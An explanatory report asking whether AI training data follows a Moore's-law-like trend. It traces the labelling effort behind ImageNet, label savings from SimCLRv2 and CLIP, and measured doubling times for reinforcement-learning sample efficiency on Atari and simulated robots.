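# Is there a Moore's law for training data? Trends in data efficiency and in the cost of producing data

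## What a Moore's law for data would mean

Training data is the material a machine learning system learns from, such as labelled photographs, pages of text, recorded games, and answers that people have written or graded. Developers train large language models on it in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word in a very large general corpus, most of it text from the web. During post-training, developers train the same model further on a much smaller set of demonstrations of good answers, people's ratings of the model's own answers, and tasks that come with a way of grading them. People wrote the web pages for their own purposes, so a developer's staff only has to collect and filter them, whereas most demonstrations and ratings exist because a developer paid someone to produce them.

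Computing has become cheaper at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. A Moore's law for data would mean that the human labour needed to give an AI system a fixed ability, such as transcribing speech with a given error rate, falls by about the same fraction every year. Training methods are plainly improving, but it is less clear whether they improve at a steady pace, and whether training examples are becoming more laborious to make at the same time.

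### Moore's law as a forecast

Gordon Moore made the original forecast in 1965, when he was research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker. He based it on manufacturing costs in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Packing more components onto one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the packaging, so each component gets cheaper. Past a certain point, too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, he drew his line through only five data points, and in 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

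Forecasters mostly use "Moore's law" to describe growth in how much computation a dollar buys, rather than growth in the number of components. They measure computation in floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The rate of growth has varied considerably. Grace (2017) checked whether hardware was still getting cheaper as fast as AI forecasts assumed, and found that a tenfold fall in price had once taken about four years but was now taking about twelve. The time for computation per dollar to double had therefore risen from 1.2 years to 3.6. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, covered 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

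The current figure is faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the performance a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Moore's law, too, has only ever been steady when averaged over many years. Some of the apparent acceleration over the older estimate may come from the method, since the older series counted each chip model once and the newer one weights chips by how much buyers spent on them.

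That was enough to make it useful. If a price follows

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt),

where μ is the yearly rate of change (negative when the price falls), then today's price and the rate together give the price in any later year. Danny Hernandez, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, that anyone in the 1960s who knew the trend would last was ready to predict the internet and smartphones. A person whose computer filled a warehouse could extend the line and read off roughly when the same machine would fit on a desk, and later in a pocket. The exponent matters enormously here. With one value the pocket computer is 20 or 30 years away, with another it is 500. Moore himself wrote in 1965 of home computers and "personal portable communications equipment".

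Technologies other than computing also show trends of this kind. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the costs of 53 technologies from successive dates in the past, using only the preceding few years of data, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the time horizon because each year's surprises add to the last year's and any mistake in estimating the rate compounds. This growth was predictable, so forecasts could include reliable error bars. The price of solar modules had been falling by about 10 percent a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that a module would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

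However, Farmer and Lafond selected these 53 technologies from a set of 66, excluding 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Coal costs about what it did in 1890 after inflation, and electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive over the decades they charted. Falling costs are common among technologies, but the cost of training data could stay flat, as coal's has. The Computer History Museum describes Moore's forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chipmakers came to treat it as a schedule their engineers had to meet. A field without a shared target like that may not improve as steadily.

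### From chips to algorithms

Better chips and better training methods both make training cheaper, but for a long time nobody had measured the pace of improvement in methods in comparable units. Researchers usually report progress as a higher score on some test. It is hard to say how much improvement a rise from 92 to 93 percent represents, or how much of it came from using a bigger computer.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held the score fixed and measured how much computation it took to reach it in successive years. They used the score of AlexNet, the neural network that set off the current wave of interest in the field in 2012. AlexNet was trained to label pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labeled by what they show. In their runs it reached 79.1 percent "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the correct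 label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test pictures. They then trained a series of later network designs, mostly from public code, and noted when in training each one first matched AlexNet. They calculated the computation used by multiplying the operations per picture, the pictures in one pass through the collection, and the passes needed.

The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Chips improving at Moore's two-year pace would have delivered a factor of 11 over the same seven years. When Hernandez and Brown used the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, as the standard, they got a halving time of 17 months, so the choice of accuracy level made little difference to the rate. The rate varied by task, and in machine translation the computation needed fell 61-fold in only three years.

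The figure of 44 is sensitive to seemingly minor choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold if its designers had stopped there. A small change in how the networks' learning rate was adjusted during training often altered the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The gain was still large, but such choices can substantially change a halving time, and they can affect measurements of data efficiency in the same way.

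Every network in this experiment trained on the same ImageNet pictures, so the method cannot show whether a newer network would have managed with fewer. In one table, Hernandez and Brown split the 44-fold gain of EfficientNet, the 2019 winner, into a factor of 2 from fewer operations per pass and a factor of 22 from fewer passes, which they call "data efficiency". But each pass goes over the same pictures again. EfficientNet went through the collection 4 times where AlexNet went through it 90 times, which saved electricity and chip time, but it used just as many labelled pictures.

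Hernandez was aware of the gap. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, he suggested that the most interesting progress in data might be "needing less data" and have little to do with building larger collections. He proposed two ways of measuring it. The first is to identify which tasks a system can learn from as few examples as a person needs. The second is to track how fast the number of examples needed for old problems falls, as the AlexNet exercise did for computation. He had few trends to report for either measure. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, looked for a compilation of changes in data efficiency over time but knew of none.

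### Hours per example and examples needed

The one milestone that Hernandez did mention involves AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind mastered the board game Go. AlphaGo learned at first from records of human games. A later version needed none, because it learned from a great many games that it played against itself. Counting examples would not have shown this change, since their number stayed huge while the human labour that went into them fell to nothing.

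This is why it helps to split the quantity of interest into two factors:

human effort per capability = human hours per example × number of examples needed

"Capability" here means a fixed level of performance on a fixed task. The first factor is the unit cost of data, measured in hours of work. If it were measured in money, it would also include the wage, which can double when a developer replaces casual workers with physicians, even if each example takes as long as before. The second factor is data efficiency, meaning how little data a training method needs to reach that level of performance.

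The two factors can pull in opposite directions, and then the result depends on which moves faster. Suppose that the number of examples needed halves every 18 months, while the hours that go into each example double every 36 months because the work gets more demanding. Starting from an invented case of 8,000 examples at half an hour each:

| Months elapsed | Examples needed | Hours per example | Total hours |
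|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 4,000 |
| 18 | 4,000 | 0.71 | 2,830 |
| 36 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 2,000 |
| 72 | 500 | 2.00 | 1,000 |

If the number of examples needed halves every 18 months while the hours per example double every 36 months, total effort halves every 36 months, half as fast as data efficiency alone would suggest. The net rate is the rate of halving minus the rate of doubling, or 1/18 − 1/36 = 1/36 of a halving per month. If the hours per example doubled every 18 months instead, total effort would stay constant. If they doubled every 12 months, total effort would double every 36 months, even as researchers correctly reported that their methods needed fewer examples.

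The factors may also influence each other. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the examples, a developer with the same budget can spend ten times as much on each one. Tucker and colleagues wrote that if an additional example became more valuable, it could become worthwhile to pay doctors or lawyers to label data, but they considered it an open question whether better data efficiency would raise or lower that value. A rising cost per example might therefore be partly a result of better data efficiency, and does not necessarily mean that data is getting scarcer.

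"The number of examples needed" also hides a complication, which has to do with how performance depends on data. Researchers describe this dependence with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many training runs and that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. In the simplest form, with the model large enough not to be the bottleneck, the error falls as a power of the number of examples n:

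error = A · n^(−b)

Each doubling of the data then cuts the error by the same fraction, which is smaller when b is smaller. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data if b = 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if b = 0.1.

An improved training method can change this curve in more than one way. Tucker and colleagues distinguish a method that multiplies the value of every example by a constant from one that acts like a fixed quantity of extra data. In the first case, the number of examples needed falls by the same factor at every level of performance, so it makes sense to quote a single halving time. Pretraining on general text can work in the second way for a specialised task. If it is worth 10,000 labelled examples, it eliminates the labelling for a task that would have needed 8,000 but makes almost no difference to one that needs ten million. A method that raises the exponent b, meanwhile, saves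 more when the performance target is higher. A halving time for data is therefore specific to a task and a level of performance, and only measurement can show how far it applies to others.

### The missing unit

A floating-point operation is the same thing in every year, except that newer chips often work with numbers of fewer digits, which makes each operation easier. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying the operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip from 2023 can be compared with one from 2025.

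The number of examples is a poor measure of how much data a dataset contains, because examples take very different amounts of work to produce. Anyone can label a picture "cat" in a few seconds, while a specialist takes perhaps half an hour to mark up a medical scan, and an engineer can take days to write a programming task with its own automatic tests. Each may count as one item in a dataset. Counting words or pixels measures a dataset's size but not its usefulness. *Trends in training dataset sizes* concludes that there is no canonical way to quantify how much data a dataset contains.

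The value of an example also depends on which model is trained on it. An image classifier learns a lot from its first picture of a zebra and almost nothing from its millionth. As models improve, examples that were once informative come to repeat what the models have already learned from other data. So even if the price per example stays constant for ten years, what the buyer gets for it may change a lot.

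Farmer and Lafond met the same difficulty in their study of technology costs and called it the problem of finding invariant units. Electricity is easy to compare over time because a kilowatt-hour doesn't change. Televisions are harder, because a 1950 set and a 1990 set each count as one television despite their differences. At least one kind of data, DNA sequence, has a consistent unit. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, tracks the cost of sequencing per million bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code. For the older sequencing technology, it counted only bases with at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Such a unit makes a trend easy to state, and OpenAI compared a 10-month doubling in the efficiency of DNA sequencing with a 2-year doubling in transistor density in its summary of the AlexNet work. Trends in training data are harder to state because training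 examples have no agreed basic unit or error rate.

The solution is to fix the ability and let the examples vary, as Hernandez and Brown did with computation. Twenty expert solutions and ten thousand crude labels are comparable if both bring a system to the same score on the same test, and the human hours spent on each can then be compared. Combining many such comparisons into a single series requires the methods that statisticians use for price indices, along with tests of whether the series changes at a constant rate.

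Without such a series, people tend to use numbers that are easier to find, chiefly total spending on data, the size of datasets, and the price of an example. These can move differently. Suppose a developer buys a million image labels at 5 cents each, for $50,000, and a year later buys 10,000 worked solutions from mathematicians at $50 each, for $500,000. Spending has risen tenfold, the purchased dataset has shrunk by a factor of a hundred, and the price per example has risen a thousandfold. But the developer spent the second budget on a different and harder ability, so the ability bought in the first year could still have become much cheaper to reproduce.

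In computing, for example, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, even as each dollar bought more computation. Costs rose because developers bought far more computation, not because Moore's law had reversed. For the same reason, growth in spending on human-made data is weak evidence that data has become more expensive.

### Who gains when less data is enough

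A Moore's law for data would affect who can build AI systems and what they can build. Tucker and colleagues divide the consequences of better data efficiency into an access effect, where more people can reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where everyone gets more out of the data they already have. The access effect favours newcomers and opens up fields where data is scarce or costly, such as ancient languages, medicine and robotics. But Tucker and colleagues think large firms would not necessarily lose their advantage, because they can gain more from the performance effect. An improvement that raises user engagement by 5 percent is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. Some products, such as self-driving cars, are useless below a certain level of reliability, and a general improvement may lift only the firms with the most data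 above that level. Needing less data can also make misuse easier. Faked video became a wider threat once a system could imitate a face from 32 frames instead of many hours of footage, though people who build defences benefit from needing less data too. Human judgement of how AI systems behave is expensive data, so oversight methods that depend on it would also become more practical.

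## Image recognition: fewer labels, more images

Every network that Hernandez and Brown compared was trained on ImageNet, whose labels people had checked by hand. ImageNet's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much work each label took. By 2021, researchers could match the accuracy of a good 2015 network without training on any of those labels. This older case is a rare one in which we can track both the hours of work per example and the number of examples needed over several years.

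### How people made ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton University, and her colleagues wanted pictures for most of the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how software sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added broader terms ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had over 10,000 candidate pictures per concept on average. But only about 10 percent of image search results at the time matched the query, so someone had to remove the rest.

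The team hired workers for this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker read the definition of a concept, looked at candidate pictures and clicked on the ones that contained it. Workers didn't have to name anything themselves, so each label is the result of a series of yes-or-no votes.

Workers made mistakes and also disagreed, especially about fine distinctions. For each concept, the team had at least ten workers vote on a first sample of pictures, then used the results to calculate how likely a picture was to match the concept given any combination of votes. Two yes votes and none against meant a 97 percent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 percent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until it passed a set confidence level. When an independent group checked the accepted pictures for 80 concepts,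 99.7 percent were correct.

The ImageNet team first considered hiring students. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, gives the calculation that put them off. Labelling 40,000 concepts, with 10,000 candidate pictures each and three people checking every picture at two pictures a second, would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years of nonstop work. With crowdsourced workers, ImageNet grew from nothing in July 2008 to 3 million pictures that December and 11 million in April 2010. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, put the workforce at 49,000 people from 167 countries. Spreading the work over so many people shortened the calendar time but did not reduce the labour.

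The cost in money is harder to determine. *Large-Scale Visual Recognition Powered by Big Data and Big Crowd* (Li, 2013) gives a figure of more than $2 million, but this is an estimate of what graduate students would have cost, not the sum paid to crowd workers.

### Seconds per accepted label

Deng and colleagues did not report working times. An estimate needs three numbers:

seconds per accepted label = candidates per accepted picture × votes per candidate × seconds per vote

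Because image search was only 10 percent accurate, workers would have had to check about ten candidates for each picture accepted. The totals Li gave in 2013 agree fairly well with this. Workers had looked at more than 160 million pictures and made more than 550 million yes-or-no decisions, and ImageNet had kept 14 million pictures. That is about 11 candidates per accepted picture and 3.4 decisions per candidate, so each accepted picture took about 39 decisions to label.

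Li's plan assumed half a second per vote. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, measured 1.7 seconds for workers who judged at their own pace whether pictures showed a certain thing, such as a dog. At these speeds, an accepted label took between 20 and 67 seconds of human work. Half a second is probably too low, since workers also had to read definitions and, in a later version of the task, pass a quiz on them. But 1.7 seconds may be too high for people who scanned a page of pictures and clicked only on the ones that matched.

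On these figures, all of ImageNet took between 76,000 and 260,000 hours. The work per label varied widely between concepts. Among the mammals, 26 percent of candidate images were correct, so their labels needed fewer rejections than most. The share was 80 percent for the bottlenose dolphin but 1 percent for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar, so most of the money spent on fanaloka labels went to checking pictures of other things.

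The unit cost could also fall without any change in the training method. Krishna and colleagues showed workers a stream of pictures at a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw the target. At that speed people react late and miss some pictures altogether, so the researchers showed the same pictures to five workers in different random orders, modelled the typical delay, and calculated which picture each keypress most likely referred to. This took half a second of work per picture, against 5.1 seconds for the usual majority vote of three, and 97 percent of the accepted pictures were correct with either method. The faster method missed more pictures that did show the target, but this matters little when the web supplies plenty more. The tenfold saving came from one redesign of the task, and at half a second per picture there is little room for further savings.

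### From 1.28 million labels to none

Most research used the subset of ImageNet chosen for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size since 2012 as 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 categories. At 20 to 67 seconds per picture, labeling them would take roughly 7,000 to 24,000 hours. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, was trained on all of them, and its first guess is correct for about 76 percent of test pictures. That accuracy can serve as the fixed level of performance.

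In 2020, researchers at Google came close to it with far fewer labels. Their method, SimCLRv2, is semi-supervised, which means it learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It first trains a large network without labels. Software makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists more similar for copies of the same picture and less similar for different pictures. To do this well, the network has to detect shapes and textures that survive the alterations, and these also help it recognise objects.

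The researchers then used labels for the first time, training the network further on a small labelled fraction of the pictures so that it learned which category names go with the features it had already found. This large network then assigned probabilities for each category to all the pictures, and a ResNet-50 learned to reproduce those probabilities. With 10 percent of the labels, the ResNet-50 reached 77.5 percent accuracy, slightly better than ordinary training with every label. With 1 percent, about 13 labelled pictures per category, it reached 73.9 percent.

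However, the "unlabelled" pictures came from ImageNet itself. Crowd workers had already discarded the nine in ten search results that showed something else, and every remaining picture belonged to one of the 1,000 categories in the test. The experiment still relied on that selection work, so although it shows that a network can do without most of the category names, it doesn't establish that a developer starting from raw search results could have saved 99 percent of the labour.

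OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, also did without the selected pictures. OpenAI collected about 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases. It trained two networks together, one to turn pictures into lists of numbers and one to do the same for text. Each training step used about 32,000 pairs and moved each picture's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of the other captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP needs only the names of the categories. For ImageNet, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each of the 1,000 categories, and the program picks the sentence whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The best version of CLIP classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, the same as the original ResNet-50, although CLIP had not trained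 on any of ImageNet's labelled pictures.

| Method | Year | ImageNet labels used in training | Pictures used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all labels | 2015 | 1,281,167 | 1.28 million | about 76% |
| SimCLRv2, 10% of labels | 2020 | about 128,000 | 1.28 million | 77.5% |
| SimCLRv2, 1% of labels | 2020 | about 12,800 | 1.28 million | 73.9% |
| CLIP | 2021 | 0 | 400 million, with captions | 76.2% |

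The table supports several halving times, depending on which results are compared. Labels fell tenfold between 2015 and 2020, which is a halving every 18 months. If an accuracy two points lower is acceptable, they fell a hundredfold, a halving every nine months. If CLIP is included, the number of labels falls to zero, which no constant halving time can produce. The number of images, meanwhile, stayed the same for five years and then grew more than 300-fold.

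The figure of zero labels also needs a qualification, because CLIP's designers repeatedly checked their work against labelled test collections during development. Labels therefore helped to guide the design, even though the network never trained on them. The designers also acknowledge that CLIP does not reduce neural networks' need for large numbers of examples, but compensates by using a kind of data that is easy to collect in bulk. Someone who looked at one picture a second would need 405 years to view all the images used in CLIP's training, counting repeats.

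People wrote the 400 million captions, but not for OpenAI, which paid for almost none of the work. If each caption took five seconds to write, together they took about 560,000 hours, more than twice the highest estimate for all of ImageNet.

### What the improved methods saved

CLIP and SimCLRv2 are only two systems. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, looked at over a hundred image classifiers and tried to separate the effects of more computation, more data and better methods. They left the networks as published, instead of retraining them as Hernandez and Brown had, and fitted a formula to the reported results:

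accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C = a₁ + a₂ · (year − 2012) + a₃ · ln(computation)

D = b₁ + b₂ · (year − 2012) + b₃ · ln(images)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either computation or images limits accuracy, no matter how much there is of the other. The year appears in both terms because methods improve over time. The ratio a₂/a₃ is the growth in computation that would have helped as much as a year of better methods, and b₂/b₃ is the equivalent growth in images. The second ratio is the growth rate of effective data, meaning the amount of data an older method would need to perform as well as a newer one does with the data it has.

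Effective computation grew by 101 percent a year and effective data by 38 percent. These rates are continuously compounded, so effective computation doubled about every eight or nine months and effective data about every 22 months. Doubling effective data means halving the images needed, so this would be close to the two-year pace that Moore settled on for chips in 1975. But the estimate for data is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −47 to +134 percent a year. At the top of that range the images needed would halve every six months, and at the bottom newer methods would need more images than older ones. The interval for computation, 25 to 215 percent, is also wide but stays above zero.

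The data estimate is so weak because many of the networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, trained on the same 1.28 million pictures, which makes it hard to measure the effect of more data. Erdil and Besiroglu had to build in assumptions about plausible values, because without them the data parameters sometimes came out unrealistic. They also assumed constant rates of improvement and warn that their results are no evidence that the rates were constant, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a Moore's law.

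They then worked out how much each factor contributed to the gains in accuracy. The answer depends on the order of the changes, since extra computation helps more if the method is already good, so they averaged over all possible orders to get what is called the Shapley value. For the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, methods that save computation account for 60 percent of the gain, additional computation for 35 percent, and methods that save data for 5 percent. Across many such steps, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45 percent of progress to computation, 45 percent to better methods and 10 percent to more data. Over three quarters of the improvement in methods went to saving computation.

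This probably reflects what researchers needed at the time. The ImageNet pictures were free and everyone had them, while computation cost money. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) reports the view of Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, that a lack of data had never held AI back. Henshall suggests that if it began to, more of the improvement might go towards saving data. We therefore can't infer from the slow rate of data saving in the 2010s how fast it could go if researchers made it a priority. The study also counts pictures rather than labels, so it would treat SimCLRv2 with 1 percent of the labels as having the full 1.28 million examples.

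Henshall's article in TIME is also the source of a chart of the number of images needed for 80.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The article relies on Epoch AI's work for its account of algorithms, and Epoch AI cautions that its own curves of this type are predictions from the fitted formula, which may not hold far from the data. Such a curve can also fall steeply even if methods get little more out of each image than before. For a developer with 1,000 times AlexNet's computation, the formula with Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimates requires about 100 billion images for 80.9 percent accuracy in 2012 and about 8,000 in 2021. The 2021 figure is eight images per category, which is not believable for a network that has seen nothing else. Almost all of the fall comes from the computation term. As methods make better use of computation, σ(C) rises, and a much smaller σ(D) is enough to reach the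 same accuracy. With the computation term held at its 2012 level, the images needed fall only 15-fold, to about 7 billion.

### Labels since CLIP

Later systems continued this trend. Meta's DINOv2, from 2023, learned from 142 million images without labels or captions, and its successor DINOv3, from 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion. Both learn general visual features, and a developer can then train a simple classifier on those features with a modest number of labels. DINOv2 still relied indirectly on earlier manual work, because Meta chose its images partly by searching the web for ones that resembled those in ImageNet and other hand-assembled collections.

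For everyday objects, a developer in 2026 can start from an existing model and collect few labels or none. Labels still matter for testing, and for subjects that the public web covers poorly, such as medical scans or faults on a particular production line. Even for these subjects, models now do part of the annotation. ImageNet's workers found their tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reported in August 2026 that Amazon would close it on September 30.

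Whether image recognition had a Moore's law for data depends on whether one counts labelling work or pictures. The labelling that a developer must pay for to recognise 1,000 common categories fell from thousands of hours to nearly none. But the number of pictures rose several hundredfold, so the saving in labour did not come from better data efficiency. Captions replaced paid labels, and they were cheap only because millions of people had already captioned their pictures for their own reasons.

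## Video games and simulated robots: a measured exponential

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, has a more uniform unit of data than image recognition, where the answer depended on whether one counted labels or pictures. At each step, the program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives the next observation and a reward, such as points in a game. Each step is one sample. A step in the video game Pong is the same in 2026 as it was in 2015, so researchers can compare how many steps agents from different years need to reach a given score.

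DeepMind's AlphaZero played 21 million board games in training. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. Hernandez had suggested tracking how fast such numbers fall, and Dorner (2021) did so in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, the most direct attempt to fit a Moore's-law curve to data efficiency.

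### Reading a trend from published curves

Like Hernandez and Brown, Dorner held performance fixed. He defined an agent's sample efficiency on a task as 1/S, where S is the number of samples the agent needs to reach a given score.

He looked at three kinds of task. The best known is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, which agents learn from the pixels on the screen. Each game has its own scoring system, so researchers convert the points to a human-normalised score:

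normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play scores 0, and a professional games tester with about two hours of practice scores 1. Dorner took the median score over the 57 games. His performance levels were the median scores of four earlier agents, starting with DQN, the 2015 DeepMind program that first learned dozens of these games from pixels.

The other tasks involve simulated bodies, such as a humanoid or a two-legged "cheetah" that has to run. In one group of tasks the agent receives exact readings of the simulation's state, and in the other it sees only pictures. Dorner used round numbers as thresholds for these tasks, for example 2,000 and 6,000 points for the cheetah with state readings.

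He didn't rerun any of the agents. He searched the literature for training curves, which plot an agent's score against the samples used so far, and noted where each curve first crossed the threshold. This gave him 13 algorithms for Atari from 2015 to 2019, 21 for control from state readings from 2015 to 2020, and 12 for control from pictures from 2018 to 2020. For the date of each publication, he took the lowest number of samples that any agent had needed by then and fitted an exponential:

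S(t) = S(0) · 2^(−t/T)

T is the doubling time of sample efficiency. A paper that set no record still adds a point at the level of the existing record, so a long stretch without progress flattens the curve.

### The doubling times and their spread

On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the performance level. For simulated robots controlled from state readings, it doubled every 5 to 24 months, with an average of 11. For those controlled from images, it doubled every 4 to 9 months, with an average of 5. Most of these doubling times are shorter than the two years of Moore's law.

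Dorner also tried two other ways of fitting the same data. One uses only the papers that set a record. The other uses the record as it stood on every day up to August 2020. A few of his results, in months:

| Task and performance level | Main fit | Record-setting papers only | Record on every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, DQN's median | 10.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Atari, C51's median | 17.8 | 1.2 | 42.6 |
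| Humanoid, 2,000 points (state) | 6.5 | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Hopper, 1,000 points (state) | 24 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Walker Walk, 400 points (pictures) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The choice of method makes little difference to the estimate for DQN's level. For C51, a stronger agent from 2017, the estimate ranges from five weeks to three and a half years depending on the method, because the record changed only once in three years, which is too little data to fit a curve.

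Even the better-supported Atari series moved in bursts, with hardly any progress in 2016. In 2017 researchers began using networks that estimate the whole range of scores an action might lead to, rather than just the average, and several quick improvements followed. The last record in Dorner's series dates from 2018. The series for control from pictures covers little more than two years, and Dorner considers its short doubling times less robust than his other results.

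Agents needed fewer samples over time to reach a fixed score, but the most ambitious projects used far more of them. The largest number of frames used per game rose from 200 million in 2015 to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. The best median score doubled every 23 months when training was limited to 200 million frames, and every 12 months without a limit. Dorner infers that roughly half of the progress in scores came from using more samples.

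### Two hours of play

The 2019 paper introducing the agent SimPLe proposed a much stricter test, now known as Atari 100k. An agent may take only 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, about as long as the human tester had practised. DQN's 200 million frames are about 925 hours of play.

The scores below come from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, who set the current record:

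| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

EfficientZero, built by Ye and colleagues, was the first agent to beat the human tester on both measures. BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), did about as well without planning ahead. Small differences between such scores mean little, because papers can report different scores for the same agent. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), for example, gives SimPLe's mean score as 0.33 rather than 0.44.

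That paper's agent, TWISTER, scored a mean of 1.62 and a median of 0.77, and the agent in *Simulus* (2025) scored a mean of 1.65. Both agents scored below the 2024 record, which still stood in July 2025 according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). In August 2026, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a higher median than BBF's but didn't compare its agent with EfficientZero V2.

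The mean is a poor guide to overall skill. EfficientZero V2 beat random play by almost 14 times as much as humans did in Breakout, and by more than 12 times as much in Demon Attack. Those two games contribute about 1.0 to its mean of 2.43.

### How agents came to need fewer samples

An agent can save samples by practising in a learned copy of the game. SimPLe trained a network to predict the next frames from the current ones and the player's action, then let the agent play in this simulated game. EfficientZero also learns a model of the game, but its model works on a compressed description of the screen instead of on pixels. Before each move, the agent uses the model to look ahead along the most promising sequences of actions.

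A model of this kind is hard to learn from rewards alone, because a reward is a single number and in many games it is usually zero. Ye and colleagues therefore added a self-supervised objective, a training goal derived from the data itself. The network predicts its own description of the next screen, and training moves that prediction closer to the description it computes when the screen arrives. This provides hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. Without this objective, EfficientZero's median score fell from 1.09 to 0.34.

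EfficientZero also changed the model to predict the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, it is hard to predict the exact step at which an idle player will lose the point, but easy to predict that it will happen soon. Without this change, the median was 0.55.

Agents can also learn more often from the samples they already have. DQN stores its past experience and updates its network once for every four new steps. BBF makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many. Updating this often on so little data tends to make a network fit its earliest experience too closely and then learn poorly from anything new. BBF therefore resets part of its network to random values at regular intervals, moves the rest halfway towards random values, and relearns from the stored samples. But when Chen and colleagues varied the number of updates per step from one to eight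 on four games, average performance rose at first and then fell.

Larger networks helped too, but only in combination with these other changes. DQN had three layers that process the image, while BBF uses a network of 15 layers, each four times the standard width. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, in the same way, its performance fell sharply. Performance also fell when Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, made BBF itself five times wider. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, dropped from 0.84 to 0.72. Pooling the estimates of five separate BBF networks, with about as many parameters in total as the wider network, gave a score of 0.96.

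### Records, tuning and cheap samples

A curve through the best published results can exaggerate progress. Records only improve, and as more teams try, one of them is more likely to get a lucky run. Dorner acknowledges that a single noisy result could remain the record for a long time, and suspects that this explains the poor fit for C51. Repeating the old record at each new publication reduces the influence of such outliers but does not remove it. He also chose tasks for their popularity, which probably favours those where progress has been steady.

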